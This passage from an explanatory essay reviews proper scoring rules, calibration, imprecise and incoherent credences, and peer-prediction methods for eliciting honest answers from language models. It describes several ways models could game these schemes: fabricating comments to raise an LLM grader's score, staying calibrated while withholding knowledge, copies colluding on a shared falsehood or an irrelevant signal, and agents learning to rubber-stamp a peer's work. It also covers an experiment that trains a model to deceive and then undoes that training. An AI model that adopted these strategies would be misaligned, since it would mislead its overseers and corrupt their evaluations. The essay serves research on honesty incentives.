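A proper reward can also be too weak to teach a model much. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They found that RLCR's reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. This is probably because a model with 5% confidence in its best guess has an expected reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the zero it gets for answering "Unknown". The researchers added another point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward to 0.0525 and keeps it optimal to report confidence honestly.

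Other groups let the model gather its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that searched the web before forecasting the outcomes of more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Training on the Brier score improved its calibration by 30–40% and reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. It scored 0.002 better than Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from late 2025, on 265 questions, but that margin is too small to show that it forecasts better.

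The guarantee can also fail when a model searches for information, because a page published after the event may reveal the answer. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasting remains optimal for agents that search, provided that no information about the outcome leaks in. If it does, the model can score well by finding the answer, and it learns little about forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions, with rewards based on the outcomes once they are known. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

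### Scoring reports written in prose

Most reports contain more than a single answer or probability. A developer could have another language model grade a written report against a trusted reference text, but reporters can game such a metric. For example, a reviewer who hasn't read a student's homework could invent plausible criticisms in the hope that some match the teacher's. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that fabricated comments can raise the expected grade from a language model. A metric can agree with human ratings of ordinary reviews and still have this weakness, because the people who wrote those reviews may not have been trying to exploit it.

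Lu and colleagues build on a method that turns prose into questions so that a proper score can grade it. A language model first summarises the teacher's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then records whether the student reviewer's text agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The method treats a point the student doesn't mention as a report of that point's usual frequency, and a proper score compares each entry with the teacher's verdict.

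Suppose 20% of submissions contain a certain error. One of the scores they discuss gives these marks:

- 1 for correctly reporting the error, and 0.375 for reporting an error that isn't there;
- 0.625 for correctly reporting that the error is absent, and 0 for missing it;
- 0.5 for not mentioning it.

A reviewer who invents the error can expect to earn 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, the same as a reviewer who says nothing. A reviewer who checks the homework and reports honestly earns more, 0.7 on average.

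The proof assumes that reviewers are either certain about a point or know only its usual frequency, and that the language model misreads what they write less than half the time. Even if the model makes worse mistakes, a reviewer with no information can't expect to do better than by saying "I don't know."

Many scores satisfy these conditions, so Lu and colleagues choose the one that best reproduces the teacher's own marks. On peer-grading data, this score matched those marks more closely than earlier methods did. The researchers tested it on reviews that students had already written and did not use it to train a model. A model in training might learn phrasings that the scoring model consistently misreads, and the assumption about misreading would have to hold for those phrasings too. The score also gives no credit for a true and important observation that isn't on the list of points.

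### Calibrated models can withhold what they know

A forecaster can easily get a low calibration error without knowing which events are more likely. In the test set used by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened. Always predicting 28.5% would give a calibration error of zero, better than all five of their trained models. But it would give a Brier score of 0.204, worse than the 0.165 achieved by the model trained on the Brier score.

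A forecaster who knows something can hide it in the same way. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of the statements it is given and 50% confident in the other half, and these confidence levels match how often the statements are true. If it reports 70% for all of them, its calibration error is zero because 70% are true, even though every report is dishonest. The model in Tan and colleagues' experiment that answered "Unknown" with zero confidence was also perfectly calibrated on those answers. We can't tell from the results whether it still knew the answers it had stopped giving.

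A model can also be honest but badly calibrated, as when it sincerely believes its answers are 90% likely to be right and only 60% are. Nor does good calibration show that a stated confidence comes from the model's own belief. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a second model estimated how often the answering model would be right, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.07. Its estimates were useful predictions about the answering model, but they were not that model's reports of its own beliefs.

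Training on a proper score discourages withholding. The model that reports 70% for everything has an expected Brier score of 0.21, which would fall to 0.17 if it reported its credences. But an auditor who sees only the 0.21 can't distinguish this model from one that can't tell the two groups of statements apart. To detect withholding from the score, the auditor would need to know how well the model could have scored.

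## Can a score draw out beliefs that are vague or inconsistent?

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that a reporter has one exact credence in each statement and that her credences obey the laws of probability. Real credences may be *incoherent*, meaning that they break these laws, as when someone is 60% confident of rain and also 60% confident of no rain. They may also be *imprecise*, covering a range such as 30% to 70%.

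### A guaranteed loss for incoherent credences

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and each report receives a Brier penalty. If it rains, her total penalty is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Reporting 0.5 for both would give a total of 0.50 in either case. The 0.5 reports *dominate* the 0.6 reports because their total penalty is lower in every possible outcome.

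The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. He also made a parallel argument about gambling. Someone who pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on rain and 60 cents for a $1 bet on no rain spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that the two arguments rule out the same credences.

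The result holds for many other scores. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) considers a reporter who gives a number to every event that can be defined from a finite list of outcomes. If the penalty is strictly proper and varies continuously with coherent reports, then for every incoherent set of numbers there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every outcome. Pruss credits Predd and colleagues with proving this in 2009 for penalties that score each statement separately and add the results. The log score is one example, and it gives a penalty of 1.43 nats for the two reports of 0.6 and 1.39 for two reports of 0.5.

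The proof starts from strict propriety, which implies that a forecaster with any coherent credences in rain and dry weather expects a lower penalty from reporting them than from reporting 0.6 and 0.6. A standard theorem of geometry then implies that some average of the penalties for coherent reports is lower than the incoherent report's penalty whether or not it rains. Pruss then shows that a single coherent report does at least as well as that average.

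A coherent report can score worse than an incoherent one. A forecaster who says 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain is coherent but receives a penalty of 1.62 if it rains. The avoidable penalty for incoherence is small. If the two reports add up to 1 + d, the avoidable penalty is d²/2, which is 0.02 when d is 0.2 and 0.0002 when d is 0.02.

### Why the score doesn't reveal them

Under the theorem, an incoherent forecaster has a reason to change her report, but not to report honestly. Once she notices that 0.5 and 0.5 would receive a smaller penalty in every outcome, she does better to report those numbers, although she believes neither. The same is true of someone whose credences are 0.9 and 0.9. A trainer who reads "0.5 and 0.5" can't distinguish either of them from a forecaster who is undecided.

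Suppose instead that she doesn't notice, because her credence shifts with the wording of the question. She gives rain 0.6 when asked whether it will rain, but gives dry weather 0.6 when asked whether it will stay dry, so her best report for rain changes from 0.6 to 0.4. The incentive theorem doesn't apply to her, because she has no single expected score to maximise. She may answer both questions honestly and still give the trainer two answers that can't both guide a decision.

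Training a model on both wordings of a question would push it towards consistent answers, since inconsistency adds to its penalty. This might make the model more useful, but we could not learn from the new answers what its credences were before the training.

### Credences that cover a range

Imprecise credences can be a reasonable response to thin evidence. In an example from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences*, you know that three of the ten balls in an urn are red and know nothing about the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is therefore between 0.3 and 1. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a credence should be only as exact as the evidence, which suggests a credence of "0.3 to 1" here.

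This differs from the ranges that forecasters often give for quantities. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored predicted ranges for case numbers. The penalty was the width of the range plus a multiple of the distance by which the true number fell outside it. If the multiple is 10, a forecast of 100 to 150 cases gets a penalty of 50 points, plus 10 for every case above 150 or below 100. A forecaster with an exact probability for every possible number of cases would also give such a range, so the range doesn't show that her probabilities are vague, although Konek treats these forecasts as imprecise.

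### Why no score rewards every honest range

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, generalised the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. The journal version of 2012 contains an impossibility theorem, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly extend. No penalty for such forecasts can meet all of these conditions:

- It is a single number, possibly infinite.
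- It depends only on the report and the outcome.
- It changes continuously as the ends of the range move.
- Whatever range a forecaster believes, her honest report is the only one that is best from her point of view.

The theorem also assumes that a forecaster who finds one report acceptable will also accept any other report that does at least as well in every outcome.

A loop of gradually changing ranges shows why the conditions conflict. The loop starts at the range 0.2 to 0.4. The upper end rises to 0.6, the lower end rises to 0.3, the upper end returns to 0.4, and then the lower end returns to 0.2. The penalty if it rains changes continuously along this loop and finishes where it began, so it must take the same value at two different ranges, just as a walker who returns to her starting point passes through some altitude twice. One of those two ranges has a dry-weather penalty no higher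 than the other's. It does at least as well in both outcomes, so a forecaster who honestly believes the other range has no reason to prefer reporting it.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the penalty under a strictly proper score could not be continuous on any region of ranges, however small, so allowing it to jump at a few places doesn't help. A designer who wants a usable numerical score must therefore give up strict propriety. Some forecasters will then be able to report a different range from the one they believe, or an exact number, without a larger penalty.

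For example, a designer could apply the Brier score to the midpoint of each reported range of probabilities. The report "0 to 1" then always gets the same penalty as "0.5", so the forecaster has no incentive to reveal which of the two she believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that something similar happens under any continuous score that meets a short list of plausible conditions, such as giving a lower penalty to a range if all of it lies closer to the truth. Each range gets the same penalty as one particular probability within it, whatever the outcome.

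According to Konek, Seidenfeld and colleagues responded by replacing the single number with a *lexicographic* score, which compares reports on one measure and uses another only to break ties. This score is strictly proper for ranges about a single event. Konek objects that standard software for training neural networks needs a numerical loss, which a lexicographic score doesn't supply.

### Scores that fit one attitude to uncertainty

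Konek's own approach treats a credence as a policy on bets. A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 to 0.7 in rain will buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains for less than 30 cents, sell one for more than 70 cents, and do neither at prices in between. Konek's scores average two kinds of error: accepting bets that lose and failing to accept bets that would have won.

We can see how this works in a simple version with one bet at every price, in which accepting a losing bet counts twice as heavily as missing a winning one. A report of "l to u" then has a penalty of

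- (1 − u)² + ½(1 − l)² if it rains;
- l² + ½u² if it stays dry.

Whether or not the event occurs, an exact report of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.375, and a report of "0.2 to 0.8" receives 0.36. A report of "1/3 to 2/3" receives only 0.333, so it dominates both. A forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.5 therefore does better to exaggerate her uncertainty, and one whose credence is 0.2 to 0.8 does better to understate it. If accepting a losing bet counted four times as heavily as missing a winning one, "0.2 to 0.8" would no longer be dominated. The score works for a forecaster only if the designer chooses weights that suit her.

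Konek aims to find, for every coherent imprecise belief, a score under which no other report dominates it. His construction for three outcomes builds the score around the belief, so a trainer who doesn't yet know the belief can't use the construction to choose the score. The construction also depends on two conjectures he has not proved. According to Singh, Chau and Muandet's *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), an earlier family of scores, which Konek introduced in *IP Scoring Rules* (2019), ties the score to a chosen balance between the best and worst expected results.

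Konek accepts that these scores encourage "tactical forecasting" but doesn't think this is always bad. Public health officials, for example, might want experts to report more cautious views than they hold. That may produce better advice, but the reports are then no longer guaranteed to match what the experts believe.

A designer can also assume that the forecaster is pessimistic. Suppose her credence in rain ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, and she chooses the report with the lowest worst-case expected Brier penalty. Her best report is 0.6, the value in her range at which rain is hardest to predict. She would also report 0.6 if her range were 0.6 to 0.95, so the designer can't learn the upper end of her range from her report.

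Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, develop this approach for forecasts that people use to make decisions. They assume that the person using a forecast chooses the action with the best worst case, and they score the forecast by the loss that follows. No report scores better than the correct range. But in any given decision problem, some ranges can be replaced by a single probability that scores just as well. The correct range has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which decision the forecast will serve, because any other range that would lead to different decisions in some cases does strictly worse in at least one decision problem.

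Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that the forecast with the best score can be badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster serves two regions and can see the sky but doesn't know which region she is forecasting for:

| | Cloudy days | Rain on cloudy days | Rain on clear days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Region B | 10% | 50% | 20% |

To minimize her average Brier penalty in the worse region, she should forecast 50% on cloudy days and 10% on clear days. Her average penalty is then 0.234 in region A and 0.178 in region B. But on clear days in region B, it rains 20% of the time, twice as often as she says. If she reported "10% to 20%" on clear days, people would know about the higher figure, and pessimists would act on it, which would raise the average penalty in region A to 0.235.

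### Drawing the attitude at random

Singh and colleagues begin with a stricter definition of a proper score, which requires the honest range to do at least as well as any other report according to every probability in the range. They prove that only a constant score satisfies this definition. A forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain has a credence of 0 to 1, so her honest report must earn the best possible score whether or not it rains. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 could copy that report, so her own honest report must also earn the best possible score in both cases.

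Their solution involves the person who will use the forecast, who has to decide how to turn a range into an action, for example by taking the midpoint or the lower end. If she announces one such rule in advance, the forecaster can report the single probability that the rule would produce instead of the range. Singh and colleagues therefore have her announce only a lottery over rules and draw one after receiving the report. The forecaster receives a share of the payoff from the resulting action.

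Suppose the forecaster's credence is 0.6 to 0.8, the payoff is the negative of the Brier penalty, and the user draws a point at random between the lower and upper ends of the reported range. The forecaster wants her to act on 0.6 if she draws the lower end and on 0.8 if she draws the upper end. Only the honest range gives the number the forecaster wants for every draw. Reporting the single number 0.7 would lower the forecaster's payoff by 0.0033 on average.

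This works only if the forecaster judges her prospects by whichever rule the user draws. When the draw selects the lower end, she must evaluate the payoff as though the chance of rain were 0.6. If she always uses the midpoint, her best report is exactly 0.7 and she has no incentive to reveal the range. The scheme also requires a decision in which every probability calls for a different action, and the user must let chance determine how cautiously to act. Singh and colleagues leave its use in machine learning to future work.

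### Should anyone hold imprecise credences?

Some philosophers take the impossibility theorem as evidence against imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb drew this conclusion in conversation. If the only purpose of a credence is accuracy, and an exact probability is always just as accurate as a range, the range has no advantage. Miriam Schoenfield has also argued that accuracy alone never favours an imprecise credence over an exact one.

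Joyce rejects the assumption that one number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise credence. On his view, if someone's credence in rain is 1/3 to 2/3 and it rains, her Brier penalty might be a range, from 1/9 to 4/9. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the same argument would make the overall accuracy of a person with exact credences indeterminate too, since she can be right about how often it rains in Seattle and wrong about where Munich is. In any case, a training algorithm must reinforce one report over another, and overlapping ranges may not determine which.

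Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to drop the requirement that an honest report be uniquely best. They think accuracy is the wrong test of imprecision, because a range of credences describes the quality of the evidence. Someone who has flipped a coin many times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen the coin, but an exact credence of 0.5 in both cases hides the difference.

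A defender of exact credences can reply that the difference will affect answers to other questions. Someone who knows the coin is fair gives a probability of 1/4 to two heads in a row. Someone who considers every possible bias equally likely gives 1/3, although both give 1/2 to heads on the first flip. A trainer can score the forecast of two heads with an ordinary proper score. For repeatable events, this is a more practical way to learn how much evidence supports a probability than any of the scores for ranges. It is harder to apply to a single event such as an election, and it misrepresents a reporter who has no exact credences.

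### How inconsistent are current models?

Researchers have measured incoherence more often than imprecision, because incoherence shows up directly in a model's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes early experiments in which GPT-4's probabilities for logically related events systematically broke the laws of probability, and its answers varied when researchers repeated the same question.

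Newer models rarely make the simplest probability mistakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, which is always an error. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. All five did worse on dose-response questions, reversing the expected order of the probabilities 28% to 33% of the time. These reversals are weaker evidence of incoherence, because the laws of probability don't require a larger dose to make an effect more likely.

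*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied a harder test to seven recent models. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and assigns a 70% probability to the source being careful. It also assigns the source's latest claim a 90% probability of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. These answers imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% probability of being true. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, asked directly for the probability of the claim, and compared the direct answer with the implied one.

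Potash measured the gap in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50% and fewer near 0% or 100%. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from inconsistency that remained when the wording changed.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
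| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large inconsistencies and uses only a subset of the questions. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but much of Gemini's inconsistency remained whatever the wording, while GLM's came mostly from variation between wordings, which averaging several answers would reduce.

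All seven models were nearly coherent on synthetic problems that stated every probability, and their probabilities for a statement and its negation almost always added up to about 100%. The largest gaps appeared when a model had to turn verbal descriptions into numbers and combine several linked claims, where the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The exact ranking is uncertain because the main comparison had only 90 questions and some models used different reasoning settings.

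A model may give incoherent answers even if its beliefs are coherent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer. The probability it assigns to the first word of an answer may differ from the probability it would write down, and it may divide its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) extracted probabilities from models' internal representations and found them more coherent than those the models stated. Their method builds in the rule that probabilities must add up, which may explain some of the improvement. But the extracted probabilities were also close to the true ones, which suggests that some of the incoherence arises when the model puts its estimate into words.

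A developer can check coherence without knowing the right answers. In Potash's experiment, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two different probabilities for the same claim can't both be correct. But the check can't detect a model that misreports consistently. For example, a model could hide what it believes by answering every question as if it had never read the source's track record, and its answers could still be perfectly coherent.

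## Can honesty be rewarded when nobody knows the right answer?

A proper scoring rule compares a report with the actual outcome, but for many questions the outcome never becomes known, or becomes known too late to motivate anyone. *Peer prediction* instead compares the report with someone else's. Economists developed it for product reviews, and researchers have since applied it to surveys, student essays and the answers of language models.

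Simply paying people to agree would not make them honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is rewarded for matching his rating, she will say she was satisfied too.

### Turning a rating into a forecast

In Miller and colleagues' scheme, introduced earlier, the website turns each rating into a forecast of another buyer's rating and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

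In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A satisfied buyer should therefore think there is a 71% chance that another buyer is satisfied, and a dissatisfied buyer should think there is a 54% chance. If the website paid buyers for agreeing with each other, the dissatisfied buyer would lie, because the other buyer is more likely to be satisfied than not. Under the log score, if she reports honestly, the website forecasts a 54% chance and her expected score is −0.69. If she claims to be satisfied, it forecasts 71% and her expected score falls to −0.75. Honesty is her best strategy because the website then submits the forecast she would have made herself.

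She has to trust the website to do this arithmetic correctly. The website must know how often good and poor products satisfy people, and buyers must accept the same figures.

Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. If every buyer always claims to be satisfied, the website forecasts 0.71 each time, the forecast always comes true, and everybody scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everybody is honest. A buyer who admits her dissatisfaction while the others still claim to be satisfied lowers her own score. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) cite a proof that with two participants and a single yes-or-no question, any such scheme that asks only for the answer has an uninformative equilibrium that gives higher rewards than honesty. They warn that peer prediction could lead otherwise honest people to misreport.

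### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, works without the website's figures. Each person gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted, and a negative score if it is less common. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the same product is poor, so 55% of buyers are dissatisfied. Satisfied buyers predicted that 29% would be dissatisfied and dissatisfied buyers predicted 46%, for an average of about 38%, so "dissatisfied" is surprisingly common. If the product is good, 85% are satisfied and the average prediction was about 68%, so "satisfied" is surprisingly common. A dissatisfied buyer believes there is a 79% chance that the product is poor. If each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual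 frequency to its average predicted frequency, she expects to score about 0.15 by answering honestly and −0.19 by answering dishonestly.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests of the method on questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and participants whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of them.

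*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that Prelec's guarantee needs infinitely many participants. Later versions work with as few as three but still require people to predict what others will say, which Shnayder and colleagues consider cumbersome because people reason badly about probabilities.

### Comparing answers to several questions

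Asking each person several questions can also discourage empty agreement. In a scheme that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, two students might mark essays as pass or fail. A student earns one point if her mark for a shared essay agrees with her peer's, and loses one point if her mark for a second essay agrees with her peer's mark for a third. The deduction offsets points for agreement that would have occurred anyway.

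Suppose half the essays deserve to pass and two honest students agree 80% of the time. Each earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average. If both pass every essay, they always agree but also always lose the point, so they earn nothing. Honesty earns more than any other strategy except both students reversing every mark, which earns the same.

The scheme can fail when there are more than two possible marks. A student who thinks an essay deserves 4 out of 5 may raise her estimate of the chance that her peer will give it a 5, and she may then gain by misreporting. Shnayder and colleagues found such correlations in marks from a large online course platform. Their *correlated agreement* scheme therefore gives credit for any pair of marks that occurs more often than it would if the marks were independent. The designer has to know which pairs these are or estimate them from reports on many essays.

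The guarantee is slightly weaker because some dishonest strategies can tie with honesty. Still, no strategy earns more than honesty, and marking without reading the essay always earns less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains when honesty is the only best strategy: no two marks may have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the peer's marks. If 4 and 5 have the same pattern, the student can swap them without earning less.

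Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed that several of these schemes reward the *mutual information* between two people's reports, which is how much one report reduces uncertainty about the other. If a person has only one piece of information, nothing she does to it before reporting, such as hiding or relabeling it, can increase its mutual information with her peer's report.

### Two models and a scorer

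Wang and Yu describe a version that is easy to apply to language models. A *source* gives an answer, a *target* gives another, and an *expert* predicts the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's. The source earns

log P(target | source) − log P(target),

the amount by which its answer improved the expert's log score.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Each believes "yes" half the time, and their beliefs agree on 80% of questions. If the expert knows this, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats when the answers match and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 nats when they differ.

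| What the models report | Source's average reward (nats) |
|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.19 |
| Source always says "yes", and the expert knows to ignore it | 0 |
| Source always says "yes", and the expert treats it as honest | −0.22 |
| Source alone reverses its answers | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.19 |

A model that lies alone does badly because its answers mislead the expert. Two models that both reverse their answers still agree 80% of the time, so they earn the same reward as two honest models. By checking a few answers, a developer could detect models that reverse everything. Other shared falsehoods are harder to detect and can earn higher rewards than honesty.

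### When a shared falsehood pays better

Suppose the two models also know what most people would answer, and they agree about that on 95% of questions. They report the popular answer every time, even when they believe it is wrong. If the popular answer is "yes" half the time and the expert has learned how often the models agree, each earns

0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.49 nats.

This is more than twice the reward for honesty. The models would earn 0.40 even if the expert still expected them to agree only 80% of the time. A model that becomes honest alone doesn't gain, and its reward falls to zero or below if its beliefs don't help predict the popular answer.

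The theorem about mutual information doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each participant has a single private signal about each question and bases its report only on that signal. A model's belief about the right answer is one signal, and its knowledge of popular opinion is another. If the expert has learned how the models' answers are related, reports based only on the first signal can't earn them more than the 0.19 nats they get for honesty. But the models can switch to the second signal, which they share more closely.

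Copies of one model don't satisfy this assumption. They have learned the same facts, misconceptions and habits of phrasing, and they can recognise the same irrelevant features of a question. Two copies could answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters and "no" otherwise. If they count correctly and half the questions have an even number, they agree every time and earn ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Copies can also earn a high reward by honestly reporting an error they share, so the developer can't treat their agreement as independent evidence that the reports are true.

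Using unrelated models should help. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and Han, 2025) uses several models built on different base models to assess another model's answers. Each assessor earns a reward based on mutual information, and the paper proves that the assessors' policies converge to a truthful equilibrium without retraining the models. But models from different developers can still have learned the same popular misconceptions, so using different base models does not guarantee that each has only one relevant signal.

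Models can reach a bad equilibrium without colluding. *PROVE* (2026) studies a game in which language-model agents decide whether to accept a peer's work. If the work is right with probability p, accepting it without evidence has an expected reward of 10p, and rejecting it has an expected reward of 10(1 − p). An agent whose peer is right 90% of the time therefore expects 9 points for accepting blindly and 1 for rejecting. Agents that learn from this feedback drift towards accepting everything. A penalty for accepting bad work can prevent this, but the necessary penalty grows without limit as the peer becomes more reliable. The game uses a different reward from peer prediction, but it shows how agents can come to support one another's mistakes by learning which choices earn more reward.

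### Why a few checked answers may work better

Gao and colleagues generalized this problem of extra signals into an impossibility result. The result covers schemes that use only the participants' reports and don't require the designer to know how the participants' signals are distributed. Because such a scheme cannot distinguish the relevant signal from an irrelevant one, there are always situations in which an equilibrium based on an irrelevant signal rewards everybody at least as well as honesty does. If the relevant signal takes effort to obtain and the irrelevant one is free, there are situations in which everybody strictly prefers the equilibrium based on the irrelevant signal.

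Their remedy is to have a trusted person check some reports. In their running example, a teaching assistant marks a random sample of the essays that students have marked. The teacher rewards a student for agreeing with the assistant if the essay was checked, and gives a fixed reward otherwise. Each student's reward no longer depends on what other students say, so students gain nothing by coordinating.

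Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, more checks are needed if students also earn peer-prediction rewards on the unchecked essays. The proof covers every scheme of this type that they knew of.

Suppose half the essays deserve to pass, and a careful student's mark agrees 80% of the time with each of two others: the assistant's mark and another careful student's. Careful reading takes effort equivalent to losing 0.03 points. Students can instead pass every essay whose title has an even number of letters, which takes no effort and is unrelated to quality.

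Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, careful marks earn 0.3 points on average against either the assistant or a careful peer. Marks based on titles earn nothing against the assistant, but 0.5 when other students use the same trick. The two approaches then need different amounts of checking:

- **Checks and a fixed reward.** The assistant needs to check 10% of the essays, since 0.1 × 0.3 equals the cost of careful reading. With slightly more checking, honest effort is a student's best strategy whatever the others do.
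- **Checks and peer prediction.** Careful students earn 0.27 after subtracting their effort, while students who use titles earn 0.5 on every unchecked essay. The assistant must check at least 46% before honesty becomes the better-paid equilibrium. She must check about 66% before a lone student would gain by abandoning the trick while everyone else uses it.

Peer prediction makes the problem worse here because it rewards students for following the group, whatever the group does. Gao and colleagues report that a system with checks and fixed rewards worked well over three years in a large class.

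The result is less helpful when trusted checks are unavailable or poor. If an irrelevant signal predicted the assistant's marks perfectly, no amount of checking would make careful reading worthwhile. Similarly, if an AI developer's human checkers believed the popular falsehood, their checks would reward models for repeating it.

### Peer prediction with a very small scorer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Their method works as follows:

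1. Several participant models answer a question, usually with a few hundred words of reasoning.
2. Each participant takes a turn as the source, paired with each of the others as the target.
3. An expert model assigns a probability to the target's exact answer, first without the source's answer and then with it.
4. The source's score rises by the difference between the two log probabilities. The method adds up these differences over all targets and experts.

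The expert can be much weaker than the participants. Before it makes its prediction, the researchers show it three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, so it can learn how the answers are related. The method can also give the expert a log score for its predictions, but the researchers did not train the experts on this score.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities for every combination of private answers. Under that assumption, no participant can raise its expected reward by lying if the others are honest. Each participant's expected reward when everyone is honest is also at least as high as in any other equilibrium. This second result relies on the fact that altering an answer can't increase its mutual information with the other answers. It therefore requires each participant to have only one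 signal, which excludes the case of the popular falsehood.

The second theorem allows participants to have different priors, provided that their priors and the experts' come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain much by lying. The idea is that a lie that exploits one expert's peculiar views won't work on a large and varied group.

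The number of participants and experts required can be very large. It depends on how strongly one participant's answer can affect the probability of another's, and on how much their priors differ. Suppose these two quantities add up to 2 nats, each question has four possible answers, and the developer wants 95% confidence that no participant can gain more than 0.1 nats by lying. The theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. However, the theorem divides by 0.1 while its proof divides by the square of 0.1, which would raise the number to about 18,000. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, even the theorem's lower figure is more than a million. Smaller groups might be enough in practice, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. But the theorem does not cover experiments with four participants and one expert.

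### Undoing training in deception

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and the researchers instructed one copy to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as each participant.

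The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary AI judge's ratings restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer-prediction training had little effect on models that had not first been trained to deceive.

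This is good evidence that a weak model can supply a useful training signal without knowing the answers. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because the researchers measured whether the answers were right. They also calculated the preferences from a fixed set of answers, so the model in training could not repeatedly try new answers and discover which falsehoods would raise its score.

### Comparing the scorer with an AI judge

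Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. In each test, the participants were copies of one model, some told to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the same models acted as judges and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

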